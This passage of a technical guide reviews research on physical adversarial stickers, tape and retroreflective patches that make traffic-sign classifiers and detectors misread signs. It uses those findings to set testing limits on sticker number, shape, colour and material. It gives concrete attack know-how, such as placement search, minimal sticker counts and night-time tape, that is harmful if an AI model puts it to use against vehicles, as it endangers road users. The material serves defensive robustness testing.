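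The most detailed evidence on several stickers comes from *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, a 2022 study by Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich. They used stickers like those vandals put on signs, with no computed pattern. They trained 11 classifiers on the German GTSRB dataset and attacked five types of sign: 30 km/h, yield, stop, no entry and children crossing. Before adding a sticker to a photograph, they matched its brightness and contrast to the photograph and blurred it sideways to imitate the car's movement.

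They compared three ways of placing the stickers:

- **Random placement** picks stickers and positions by chance. The researchers repeated it 100 times per experiment and checked that the stickers had reached every part of the sign.
- **Saliency-based placement** calculates how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's score for the sign. It centres a sticker on the most influential point, rules out that area plus a margin, and moves on to the next point.
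- **Monte Carlo placement** tries every available sticker at 100 random positions. It keeps the sticker and position that raise the classifier's loss most, then adds the next sticker in the same way.

For Monte Carlo placement, the score of a new sticker *s* is the average loss over all *n* photographs of the sign:

$$L(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i+o+s),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *o* is the set of stickers already in place, *xᵢ* a photograph, *yᵢ* its correct label and ℓ the loss of the classifier *f*. Five rounds take 500 trials for each available sticker, instead of 75 million. This shortcut can miss the best combination, since the best pair of stickers may not include the best single one.

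In the digital tests, up to five random stickers, or about 20% coverage, caused no significant drop in accuracy. Monte Carlo placement lowered accuracy more than the other two methods on all five types of sign. Two or three well-placed stickers were enough to cut accuracy on the children crossing sign to nearly zero, because the figures that identify it are close together in the middle.

For the field tests, the researchers put stickers on real signs and drove towards them from 50 m away while a phone filmed from the dashboard. They compared the Monte Carlo arrangements with RP2 and with Brown and colleagues' general-purpose patch. The table gives the share of video frames classified correctly, averaged over three classifiers for the children crossing sign and two for each of the other signs.

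| Stickers | Coverage | 30 km/h | Yield | Stop | No entry | Children crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.85% | 100% | 100% | 99.64% | 100% |
| General patch | 23.96% | 100% | 99.37% | 100% | 100% | 99.37% |
| RP2 | 19.9% | 29.22% | 67.12% | 100% | 71.95% | 1.13% |
| Monte Carlo | 18.06% | 0.71% | 2.59% | 100% | 5.15% | 0.7% |

The general patch covered the largest area but had almost no effect. Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that covering the features a classifier relies on matters more than adding a striking pattern, and they also attribute RP2's partial success to its choice of positions. A tester who allows five stickers but places them at random will therefore learn very little about a deliberate attack.

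The 0.71% for the 30 km/h sign is less alarming than it looks, because a person might not have been able to read the sign either. The attacks concentrated on covering the 3, which is all that distinguishes this sign from the 20 and 80 km/h signs. Stickers placed this way therefore belong in the separate symbol test. The yield sign is probably better evidence of a failure specific to machines, because people can recognize it by its outline without reading a digit. The study didn't test human readers, so this is a guess.

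None of the attacks fooled the classifiers on the stop sign. GTSRB contains no other sign that resembles it, and the Monte Carlo attacks on different classifiers didn't converge on one feature to cover. A successful arrangement of five stickers may still exist, because the search checked so few. But a supplier who tests only stop signs may be testing the easiest case, so a requirement should include at least one sign that differs from similar signs by a single digit or symbol.

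Monte Carlo arrangements also worked on classifiers they weren't made for. Those computed on ResNet18, the most useful model for the attacker, reduced average accuracy across all 11 classifiers to 30%, compared with 91% for the general patch. The 30% figure may overstate how well the stickers would transfer to a production car, because all 11 classifiers were trained on the same dataset.

The study has other limits. It tested only classifiers, so no detector had to find the stickered sign first. The designs all date from 2017 or earlier. The researchers used only one printing method and note that they did not try other materials, such as fluorescent stickers.

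### When a sticker hangs over the edge

Bayzidi and colleagues calculate coverage as the overlap between the sign and the stickers, divided by the area that the two occupy together:

$$C=\frac{|m\cap o|}{|m\cup o|}$$

where *m* is the sign face and *o* the stickers. If every sticker lies entirely on the sign, the overlap is the stickers' area and the combined area is the sign's, so *C* is ordinary coverage. An overhanging sticker changes both parts of the fraction. Suppose half of a 481 cm² sticker sticks out past the edge of the 30-inch sign. The overlap falls to 240.5 cm² and the combined area rises to 5,050.5 cm², which gives 4.8%. The sticker actually covers 5.0% of the face.

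The error is small here but grows with the overhang. A sheet twice the area of the sign could cover the whole face and still score only 50%. Dividing by the area of the sign face alone avoids this error, and the fit rule in the placement mask excludes overhanging stickers anyway.

### Dividing the same area into more pieces

The German study doesn't isolate the effect of the number of stickers, because each extra one also added area. Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Adversarial Scratches* by drawing curves one pixel wide on 1,000 ordinary photographs and dividing a fixed allowance of 400 pixels among one to five curves.

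| Curves | Photographs misread | Average pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 187 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 280 |
| 3 | 97.9% | 332 |
| 4 | 97.9% | 360 |
| 5 | 97.9% | 373 |

Adding a second curve produced most of the gain, and adding a fourth or fifth produced none. Some of the gain came from covering more area, since a single curve used less than half of the allowed area on average. The researchers stopped at five because an attacker has to position the curves accurately relative to one another, which gets harder with each added curve.

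Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, found a similar trend with square patches on a classifier of everyday photographs. One patch succeeded on 90% of images, two on 94% and four on 99%. On a dataset of much smaller pictures, the rates were 50%, 69% and 79%. They write that the attacked area stayed the same, but they also describe adding new regions to the first, so extra area may explain part of the increase.

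In the same paper, the team attacked a person detector with a patch covering 20% of the area of each person's box, then with two patches covering 10% each. The success rate fell from 81% to 51%, but the team had computed the pattern for a single patch and shrunk it to make the pair, so the result doesn't show that two stickers are weaker. A tester has to compute new patterns for each permitted number of stickers.

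Published positions can be misleading for a similar reason. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reports that RP2 rarely worked with the sticker positions that Eykholt and colleagues had published for stop signs. The researchers got a stronger attack by searching for the best position for each of several square stickers, which together covered about 5% of the image.

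Using more stickers doesn't always make an attack stronger. In Etim and Szefer's tests with plain black rectangles, the best single sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign's size and produced an average confidence of 80% in the wrong labels. The best pair measured 25% by 45% each and produced an average of 64%, despite covering a slightly larger total area. A plain sticker works mainly by hiding parts of the sign, and one large block may do that better than two smaller ones.

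The number of stickers can affect a defence even more than the classifier it protects. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested Themis, a program that searches for a compact area of unusually strong activity inside the network, hides it and checks whether the network's answer changes. In a mix of clean and successfully attacked images, Themis correctly classified 98% as clean or attacked when each attacked image had one patch, 64% with two patches and 58% with four. Guessing would have scored 50%. Their own detector, which doesn't assume a single patch, scored about 97% in all three cases. A supplier with a defence like Themis could pass a test with one sticker and fail the same test with two, so results should be reported separately for each number of stickers.

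### Choosing the permitted shapes

Limiting the shape of stickers keeps the search manageable and lets different laboratories make the same stickers. The main options differ in how much detail the drafter has to specify.

| Shape | What defines it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Two sides and an angle | Includes very thin strips unless there is a minimum width |
| Circle | Diameter | Its bounding box overstates its area |
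| Curved strip | Three points and a width | Can cross several features at once |
| Free outline | A full drawing | Too many possible shapes to search |

*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) explains that free outlines leave far too many combinations to try, because the attacker may decide for every pixel whether it belongs to the patch. Even on a coarse grid of 100 squares, an attacker who may fill any ten has about 17 trillion choices. A requirement can instead specify a few irregular shapes as fixed drawings.

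Leaves are an obvious shape to test because they end up on signs without any attacker. Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, digitally placed a single maple, oak or poplar leaf on five signs and searched over its position, size and eight rotations. LISA-CNN misclassified 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf. All three leaves worked on the merge sign, only the maple leaf worked on the stop sign, and none worked on the yield sign. The square around the leaf ranged from 10% to 50% of the sign's area, so the leaf itself covered less.

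A circle fills only 79% of its bounding box, so measuring a round sticker by its box overstates its coverage. *APRICOT* (2019), a set of photographs of printed patches, found that square patches did slightly better than circular ones, and suggests that this may be because both were measured by their bounding boxes. Coverage should always refer to the area inside the sticker's outline. The shape can also affect which mistake a detector makes, as detectors often mistook square patches in that dataset for kites and round ones for doughnuts.

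A curved strip needs less description than its appearance suggests. Giulivi and colleagues define each of their curves by three points:

$$B(t)=(1-t)^2P_0+2(1-t)t\,P_1+t^2P_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The curve starts at *P*₀, ends at *P*₂ and bends towards *P*₁. Six coordinates and a width therefore specify a strip that a person could reproduce with tape or a marker pen.

Some defences work only for the patch shapes they were designed for. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) assumes a square patch and can handle other shapes only if the defender knows them in advance. A strip 1 cm wide across the full 76 cm of the stop sign has the same area as an 8.7 cm square, but a window just large enough to cover the square would cover only about a ninth of the strip. A supplier's results for squares therefore can't be used to judge how well a defence handles strips.

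### How thin lines get around an area limit

In 2020, Alibaba and Tsinghua University held a contest in which entrants had to make objects in photographs invisible to detectors. The rules allowed fewer than ten connected patches, covering less than 2% of the image in total. Several entrants met these limits with thin lines that still stretched across whole objects.

*DPAttack* (Wu, Dai and Xia, 2020) took second place with grids and star-like shapes. A grid of two horizontal and two vertical lines on each object hid everything from the YOLOv4 detector in all the test images, while changing 0.87% of the pixels on average. The same design hid everything from Faster R-CNN in 62% of the images. Because the lines of a grid touch, the whole grid counted as one patch.

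*Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* (Bao, 2020) uses crosses centred on each object and argues that squares and circles waste pixels by concentrating them in one place. Bao reports that thinner crosses worked better but gives no figures for different widths. In *Object Hider* (2020), Zhao, Yan and Wei raised their contest score from 1,507 to 2,400 with grid-like patches. The score also rewarded using fewer pixels, and the team combined results from several grid densities, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of shape alone.

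Thin lines also fool classifiers on traffic signs, at least digitally, though none of these entries attacked signs specifically. Giulivi and colleagues compared three one-pixel curves with a 20 by 20 pixel square on photographs of signs, keeping both attacks within the sign's outline. The curves fooled the classifier on every sign and the square on 97.5% of them. The attacks differed more in the number of attempts they needed, with a median of 6 for successful attacks with curves and 195 for those with the square.

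The table applies the same calculation to the stop sign. It shows the straight lines that could be made from the 481 cm² that a 10% coverage limit allows.

| Width of line | Total length | Lines that cross the sign from edge to edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | 48 m | 63 |
| 0.5 cm | 9.6 m | 12 |
| 1 cm | 4.8 m | 6 |
| 1.5 cm | 3.2 m | 4 |
| 3 cm | 1.6 m | 2 |

Even a 1% limit would allow one line 0.6 cm wide across the entire face. A limit on the number of connected pieces doesn't help, because two horizontal and two vertical lines, each 1 cm wide, form a single piece that covers 6% of the sign.

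The thinnest lines probably pose little threat on the road. If the sign is 100 pixels wide in the image, each pixel covers about 0.8 cm of it, so the camera would blend a 0.1 cm line with the surrounding colour. Giulivi and colleagues found that a simple filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, restored the correct answer in 77% of their successful attacks on ordinary photographs. They did not print their curves or test them from several viewpoints. A minimum width therefore saves the tester from searching through many attacks that would fail anyway.

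### Limits on width, gap and number

The minimum width shouldn't be so large that it excludes common tape, though. The 3 cm minimum in the first example of a patch budget would have excluded the electrical tape that made two Teslas misread a speed limit, since such tape is usually 1.9 cm wide. A minimum of 1.5 cm would include it. The minimum should stay in centimetres for every size of sign, because tape doesn't get wider on a larger sign.

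A limit on the number of stickers also needs a minimum gap between them. Without one, an attacker can put three stickers edge to edge to make one larger sticker, and laboratories may disagree about whether a sticker with a narrow cut through it is one piece or two. With a gap of at least 2 cm, anyone can count the pieces with a ruler. However, the gap is visible to the camera only at close range. When the stop sign is less than about 38 pixels wide in the image, a 2 cm gap is less than one pixel wide, and neighbouring stickers blend together.

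If the requirement permits only rectangles and applies the gap rule to all of them, it also excludes grids, because the four lines of a grid count as four rectangles and break the rule where they cross. Separate strips are still allowed, which is reasonable because tape is cheap and easy to apply.

Three stickers is a sensible upper limit for the main test. Accuracy on the children crossing sign collapsed with two or three stickers, using more than three scratches did not make the attack more effective, and a computer can check every arrangement of three stickers on a 100-position mask in under half an hour. The tester should run separate searches for one, two and three stickers, with the same total area available each time. If a drafter allows five, the requirement must also specify the search method and the number of trials, because a few hundred failed attempts are weak evidence when there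 are 75 million possible arrangements.

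## Setting limits on colour, print and material

A colour limit has to apply to the finished sticker because the optimizer chooses colours in a computer file, while the vehicle's camera records ink on paper or vinyl in whatever light falls on the sign. Two laboratories can use the same file, size and position and still test different stickers, because their printers produce different colours.

### From the file to the camera

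An image file usually describes a colour by three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. A printer can reproduce only some of these colours. This range, called the printer's gamut, depends on the inks and the paper. When a file contains a colour outside the gamut, the printing software replaces it with one that the printer can reproduce.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured printing errors for patches on vehicle roofs seen from the air, but the printing problem is the same for signs. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then calculated how far each printed colour was from the one requested. They used the CIEDE2000 scale, which approximates how different two colours look to people. A difference of about 1 is just noticeable side by side. The median error was 14.4, and one colour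 in twenty was off by more than 24.9. The printed colours were also much duller, with an average colour strength (chroma) of 32.7 instead of 60.1.

A scanner uses its own constant light, so the scanned chart shows only the error introduced by the printer. Schack and colleagues photographed a patch printed on standard paper and also found it less saturated than the digital file. They report that its appearance depended heavily on the surroundings and the camera. A requirement can set the sticker's colour, but the test settings should specify the light and the camera.

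### The non-printability score

RP2 handles printing with a penalty in its objective, the non-printability score (NPS). Eykholt and colleagues took it from Sharif and colleagues, who designed it in 2016 for printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. The formula is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}\lvert \hat p-p'\rvert$$

where *P* is a list of printable colours, *R(δ)* is the set of different colours in the pattern, and |*p̂* − *p′*| is the straight-line distance between two colours. For each colour in the pattern, the attacker multiplies its distances to every printable colour, then adds up the products. A colour on the list is at distance zero from itself, so its product is zero.

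Suppose the list contains only black (0, 0, 0) and white (1, 1, 1).

- Mid grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is 0.866 from each, so it scores 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.75.
- Near-black (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.173 from black and 1.559 from white, so it scores 0.27.
- Pure black scores 0.

A pattern that uses all three colours scores 1.02. The score is a penalty with no pass mark, so it is impossible to tell whether 1.02 is acceptable.

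The score also depends on the list of printable colours in ways that have little to do with printing. If the list contained only black, near-black would score 0.17. Adding white would raise that to 0.27, even though the printer could then make more colours. If the list contained all eight corners of the colour range (black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow), mid grey would be 0.866 from each and would score 0.32, less than half its earlier score, although no printable colour would be any closer to it.

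RP2 counts each different colour once, so a single grey speck scores as much as an entirely grey sticker. Ten greys almost identical to mid grey score about 7.5 in total, although they look like one grey that scores 0.75.

Other papers use the same name for different formulas. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), which hides people from a detector, adds up each pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) squares that distance, and *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) averages over the pixels instead of adding them up. With black and white as the printable colours, one pixel gets the following scores:

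| Formula | Near-black | Mid grey |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all distances | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Distance to the nearest colour | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Square of that distance | 0.03 | 0.75 |

A rule such as "NPS below 0.5" would therefore be meaningless unless it specified the formula, the colour list and the number of pixels. The formula also has no term for sunlight, faded ink or the vehicle's camera. Shrestha and colleagues point out that researchers typically calculate the score from a generic set of colours, without measuring the printer they use.

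### How much printing errors weaken an attack

A simple test of whether the score helps is to print one sticker computed with it and one without, and compare them. Published comparisons come close to this but also change other things.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, compared two digital patches that hide people from the YOLOv2 detector. A score of 100 means the detector finds everyone it found without a patch, and a lower score means a stronger attack. The patch made with the NPS penalty scored 25, and the one made without it scored 45. The penalty seems to have helped the attack, which is strange because the patches weren't printed and a penalty should only restrict the optimizer. With just one patch of each kind, chance could explain the gap.

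In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), a robot car carried a patch past a traffic sign to make another robot car read the sign as a stop sign. Printed patches optimized with NPS succeeded in 1.3% to 3.0% of frames, and unchanging patches on a screen succeeded in 15% to 30%. The screen patches also used a neural network that predicted how the camera would record the screen's colours and contrast. Without it, they failed completely. This is good evidence for modelling what the camera records, at least for screens, but the comparison with printed patches doesn't separate the effect of NPS from the effect of paper.

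*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (Shao, 2023) measured how much colour error a patch can tolerate. It tested two digital patches on 1,000 everyday photographs. One used the full range of brightness, and the other used only about a quarter of it, which made it less conspicuous. The table gives the targeted success rates after different kinds of damage.

| Change to the patch | Full brightness range | Quarter of the range |
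|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| Same colour shift everywhere | 90.8% | 75.3% |
| Random colour errors up to 10% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| Random colour errors up to 20% | 83.3% | 27.3% |
| Slight blur | 47.8% | 10.1% |

The full-range patch survived large colour errors but lost almost half its success to a slight blur. The subdued patch was much more sensitive to random colour errors. Shao added random noise to the pixels, whereas a printer tends to make the same error wherever the same colour appears. The effect of a real print therefore probably lies somewhere between that of the uniform shift and that of the random errors.

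An inaccurately printed sticker can still be a serious attack, particularly if its pattern has strong contrast. If the pattern is subdued, a bad print might make the test much too easy to pass. The tester should check that the sticker printed as intended before counting a failed attack as evidence that the system is robust.

### Stricter limits on colour

Four alternatives are easier to check than the score.

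| Method | What the tester does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed palette | Uses only listed colours | The chosen colours may make a weak attack |
| Measured printer profile | Prints and measures a chart, then optimizes with those colours | Applies to one printer, ink and paper |
| Maximum colour difference | Measures the finished sticker against a reference | Someone has to choose the tolerance |
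| Learned model of print and capture | Trains a program to predict the recorded colours | Applies to one camera and lighting set-up |

**Fixed palette.** Black and white are the simplest choice. *Ti-Patch* (2024), an attack on software that rates video quality, uses them because they print with less distortion than other colours. Even with only these two colours, Eykholt and colleagues' art stickers fooled LISA-CNN at all 15 camera positions.

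Shrestha and colleagues tested palettes more systematically in simulated images, attacking SegFormer-B0, a model that labels every pixel. The eight-colour palette measured from their printer gave a success rate of 15.1%. Palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 printable colours gave between 10.7% and 12.6%, with no trend as the number increased. Three random eight-colour palettes, with similar lightness and colour strength to the measured one but different hues, gave 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Repeated runs with a single palette typically varied by about 2 percentage points, so the choice of hues clearly mattered.

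A limit of "at most eight colours" is therefore too vague. The drafter should list the colours, and the tester should try more than one palette if the requirement allows a choice.

**Measured printer profile.** A tester can also restrict the optimizer to colours that the printer has produced. Shrestha and colleagues compared a patch made this way with one that used evenly spaced colours from the full digital range. They kept the other settings identical and ran each optimization three times. The table gives the average failure rates for four of their target models, with an ordinary decal of the same size for comparison.

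| Target model | Ordinary decal | Full digital range | Printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 (labels pixels) | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 (labels pixels) | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| CLIPSeg (finds "a car") | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

Printable colours made the attack stronger on two of these models and weaker on the other two, so a supplier can't assume that a printer's limits protect against the attack. These results come from simulated images too. When the team put printed decals on model vehicles, none of the attacks succeeded, but the test was too small to rule out success rates up to 13.3%, including the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted.

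**Maximum colour difference.** The most direct check is to measure the finished sticker with a colour-measuring instrument and compare it with a reference. It makes more sense to print and measure the palette first, and write those measurements into the requirement, than to use the original file as the reference. A comparison with the file will often fail for no useful reason. At a tolerance of 10, more than half the colours on Shrestha and colleagues' chart would have failed it. With measurements from the printed palette, a second laboratory can adjust its own printer until its colours match within the tolerance.

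No experiment has established the right colour tolerance for signs. Shao's results suggest that a subdued pattern needs a tighter tolerance than black and white blocks do. A laboratory could find a reasonable value by printing some stickers slightly off-colour and seeing how far the colour can shift before the results change.

**Learned model of print and capture.** *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) printed a chart of 512 colours, photographed it from 50 cm and trained a small neural network to predict the photographed colour from the one in the file. An attacker can run the pattern through such a network during optimization, so that the target model receives approximately what the camera will record. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, uses the same idea with a printed reference board.

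*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) argues that even this preparation isn't enough, and that attackers need to optimize patches in the physical scene. That would be hard to do on a public road, so a learned model is a practical compromise. The model doesn't limit what a sticker may look like, so it belongs in the instructions for computing a strong attack, next to the range of simulated views.

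### Smoothness and fine detail

Shao's blur result suggests that loss of detail can matter more than colour error. Attackers often try to prevent this loss with the total variation penalty, which favours smooth patterns.

Suppose a sticker is 10 cm square and the file has one pixel per centimetre. If the left half is black and the right half white, ten pairs of neighbouring pixels differ by 1, so the total variation is 10. A checkerboard of 1 cm squares contains the same amount of black and white, but all 180 neighbouring pairs differ, so its total variation is 180. If the attacker saves both designs with pixels half as wide, the totals double to 20 and 360, although the printed stickers haven't changed. Total variation is therefore no better than NPS as a limit unless the requirement also fixes the resolution of the file.

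The penalty doesn't always help the attacker either. Bagley and colleagues made many patches with and without it and got almost the same average results in digital tests. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) reports that total variation worked less well on faces than rescaling the pattern.

Bagley and colleagues got better results by building the patch from small regions of uniform colour. Their best patch lowered the detection score to 16, compared with 25 for the older patch made with NPS. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions worked poorly, so the regions had to be fairly small. The new patches also did better in most tests on a screen 2 to 9 m away, although the results were erratic.

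How much detail is worth printing depends on the camera. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many cells of the pattern fit across one pixel of the camera image:

$$\rho=\frac{R\,g}{s}$$

Here *R* is the number of cells across the patch, *s* is the width of the patch and *g* is the width of the surface that one image pixel covers. Their patch had 256 cells across 2 m and each image pixel covered 5.6 cm, so each pixel blended about seven cells across its width into one colour.

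The same calculation works for a sticker on the example stop sign. Suppose the sign is 300 pixels wide in an image taken from 5 m away.

| Distance | Width of the sign in the image | Width covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 300 pixels | 0.25 cm |
| 20 m | 75 pixels | 1.0 cm |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 2.5 cm |

Black and white lines must each be at least one pixel wide in the camera image to show up as separate stripes, and in practice somewhat wider because the lens and the car's movement cause blur. If testing starts at 5 m, a tester can leave out detail finer than 0.25 cm to save computing time without weakening the attack.

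Fine detail also lets an attacker get around a black and white palette. At 20 m, a checkerboard of 0.2 cm squares looks uniformly grey to the camera, and an attacker can produce any shade of grey by changing the proportion of black to white. Preventing this at distances up to 50 m would mean banning detail narrower than about 2.5 cm, which would also ban patterns that work at close range. It is better to allow the greys, since real attackers can print them too.

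Limits that each seem reasonable can remove most of an attack's effect when combined. In one comparison, Shrestha and colleagues restricted a patch's fine detail, smoothness and palette, and kept it close to an ordinary design. Its success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. Because they added these restrictions together, we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered most. A tester should therefore also run the attack without the optional restrictions.

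### Materials that look different at night

A colour limit normally describes how a sticker looks in daylight. Red retroreflective tape on a stop sign may be almost invisible by day but can stand out brightly in headlights at night.

Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *WIP: Adversarial Retroreflective Patches*, used retroreflective tape to hide a 30-inch stop sign from a small detector, YOLOv3-tiny. They photographed the clean sign at night in the beam of a motorcycle headlight and divided it into a grid of 50 cells. They then searched for the best cells to cover, simulating the lit tape as white rectangles that each covered about 2.4% of the sign face. Finally, they put real tape on the sign and took 20 photographs from each position.

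| Position | Clean sign missed | Attack success, simulated tape | Attack success, real tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m, straight ahead | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 m, straight ahead | 15% | 80% | 90% |
| 7 m, straight ahead | 45% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 m, 30° to one side | 0% | 80% | 65% |
| 5 m, 30° to the other side | 0% | 10% | 35% |

The results at 3 and 5 m are good evidence that the tape affected the detector. At 7 m, the detector missed the sign with tape in 50% of the photographs and the clean sign in 45%, a difference of one photograph in 20. The simulation had predicted that the tape would succeed every time at 7 m. The results may differ because real red tape doesn't shine plain white.

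The study did not measure success in daylight, so the claim that the tape is harmless by day is plausible but untested. The test distances were short, and the headlight was level with the centre of the sign, whereas a car's headlights are usually well below it. Tsuruoka and colleagues call the study preliminary and plan tests with other materials and more realistic positions. Even so, a requirement to test stickers only by day would miss this attack.

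Road sign rules already treat day and night separately. US federal rules define each sign colour as a region on a standard colour chart, with different regions for daylight and headlights. FHWA's manual also sets minimum retroreflectivity levels that road agencies must maintain. For a stop sign, the white parts must return at least 35 candelas per lux per square metre and the red parts at least 7, with the white at least three times as reflective as the red. The European standard EN 12899-1 covers both colour and retroreflectivity.

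These rules apply to the sign, not to what somebody sticks on it, but they give a drafter suitable units and measuring methods. They also help explain the attack. New red tape on an old sign could return as much light as the white letters, reducing the contrast that makes the word STOP readable at night. The drafter can specify the tape by its type under ASTM D4956, the US specification for retroreflective sheeting, so that another laboratory can buy a comparable product.

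### Fluorescence, gloss and infrared

Fluorescent film absorbs ultraviolet or blue light and gives it off as a visible colour. In daylight it can look brighter than any ordinary ink, so a palette measured from a normal printer doesn't cover it. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on signs that uses transparent fluorescent ink, but the ink needs an ultraviolet lamp, so a limit that allows only stickers excludes the attack. A drafter can either exclude fluorescent materials or name a particular film and test it in daylight, where it needs no extra equipment.

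Gloss mainly affects how repeatable the test is. A glossy surface reflects the sun or a lamp strongly in one direction, so a pattern that is clear from one angle may disappear behind a bright reflection a few degrees away. Matte paper gives steadier results, but an attacker who wants a sticker to survive rain will probably choose vinyl, which is often glossy. The simplest solution is to test both and report the results separately.

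Matching visible colours doesn't guarantee that two laboratories have made the same sticker if the vehicle's camera also records near-infrared light. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) reports that many car cameras have no filter to block this light. The paper's attack uses a flashlight, but a missing filter can also change how a sticker appears. Two black inks that look identical to people can reflect different amounts of infrared, and an unfiltered camera may record one as noticeably lighter. The requirement should name the ink as well as the colour, or the tester should compare samples through the vehicle's own camera.

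For the example stop sign, the colour and material part of the patch budget could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Colours | Black and white, recorded as measurements of a printed reference sample |
| Tolerance | CIEDE2000 difference of at most 5 from the sample |
| Finest detail to print | 0.25 cm |
| Stock and finish | Matte paper and glossy vinyl, with results for each |
| Ink | Named product, the same for all stickers |
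| Extra material at night | Red and white retroreflective sheeting of a named ASTM type |
| Light | Daylight for all printed stickers; low-beam headlights for printed stickers and sheeting |

The tolerance of 5 is a starting value, and the laboratory should adjust it after testing the off-colour prints. The tester has to compute separate designs for the night test because, under headlights, plain paper looks dark beside the reflective sign.

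## Testing or proving robustness within the limits

A patch budget defines which stickers are within the limits, but the drafter must also decide how thoroughly the tester has to check them. The tester can try random stickers within the budget, search for the most damaging one, or try to prove that none of them can change the system's output. A supplier can easily present one kind of evidence as if it were another.

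| Evidence | What a good result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random stickers | Stickers placed without a plan rarely cause an error | No information about an attacker who chooses carefully |
| Optimized stickers | A search with a stated amount of effort found nothing that works | A better search may succeed |
| Proof | No sticker in the budget changes the answer on these photographs | So far practical only for small stickers |

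### Random stickers

In a random test, a computer picks the position, angle, size and design of each sticker, and the tester counts the signs that the system gets wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure in 300 trials raises the 1% bound to about 1.6%.

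The trials have to be independent. Three hundred video frames of one stickered sign are closer to one trial than to 300, because the sticker, sign and light are the same in every frame.

The 1% also applies to randomly drawn arrangements, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. Suppose one arrangement in 100,000 makes the car misread the stop sign. Three hundred random trials have a 0.3% chance of including it, so the system will almost certainly pass. An attacker who finds that arrangement on a computer can put it on every stop sign in town, and the car will fail at all of them. Bayzidi and colleagues saw something similar: five random stickers hardly affected their classifiers, but two or three well-placed ones ruined accuracy on the children crossing sign.

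A random test is still worth running, since many people put stickers on signs without thinking about cameras. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) and the company LatticeFlow, used a stricter version in *Robustness testing of AI systems*. They counted a photograph as robust to a kind of change only if their tests found no misclassification within the limits. They left out photographs that the classifier misread before any change.

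Berghoff and colleagues' two classifiers read 97.4% and 99.0% of clean German signs correctly. When the team added one generic sticker and varied its position, size and orientation, only 33.8% and 27.2% of the signs were robust. This is compatible with Bayzidi and colleagues' result for random stickers, because a sign that fails at one position in a hundred barely changes an average over positions, but Berghoff and colleagues count it as a failure. Readers need the sticker's exact limits, which the team gives in a separate technical report, before comparing these robustness figures with those from other studies.

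In tests by Berghoff and colleagues, the more accurate of two classifiers did better against noise, rotation and changes of scale, but worse against stickers. A supplier therefore can't use good results on ordinary disturbances as evidence of robustness to stickers. Combining disturbances usually reduced robustness. One classifier was robust to shifts on 94.7% of signs and to changes of scale on 93.0%, but to both together on only 85.5%. Testers should therefore vary the sticker and the view at the same time. Berghoff and colleagues expect manufacturers' models to do better than theirs, and say that their tests cover deliberate attacks only to a limited extent.

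### Optimized stickers

In an optimized test, the tester acts as the attacker and searches for the most damaging sticker that the budget allows. If the attack works, the system is vulnerable to at least that sticker. A failed attack is harder to interpret because the tester may have stopped too early. The requirement therefore has to specify the tester's effort as well as the budget.

| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
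|---|---|---|
| Model access | Full access to the detector, the classifier and any defence | An attack that ignores the defence may fail for that reason alone |
| Steps | 1,000 per start | An unfinished optimization produces a weak sticker |
| Restarts | 20, with different patterns and positions | Some starts get stuck |
| Images | 50 photographs to compute the sticker, 200 others to score it | A sticker may work only on the photographs used to compute it |
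| Scope | One sticker for all signs of a type | A separate sticker for each photograph is stronger but less realistic |
| Views | All the test distances and angles | A sticker computed for near views may fail from farther away |

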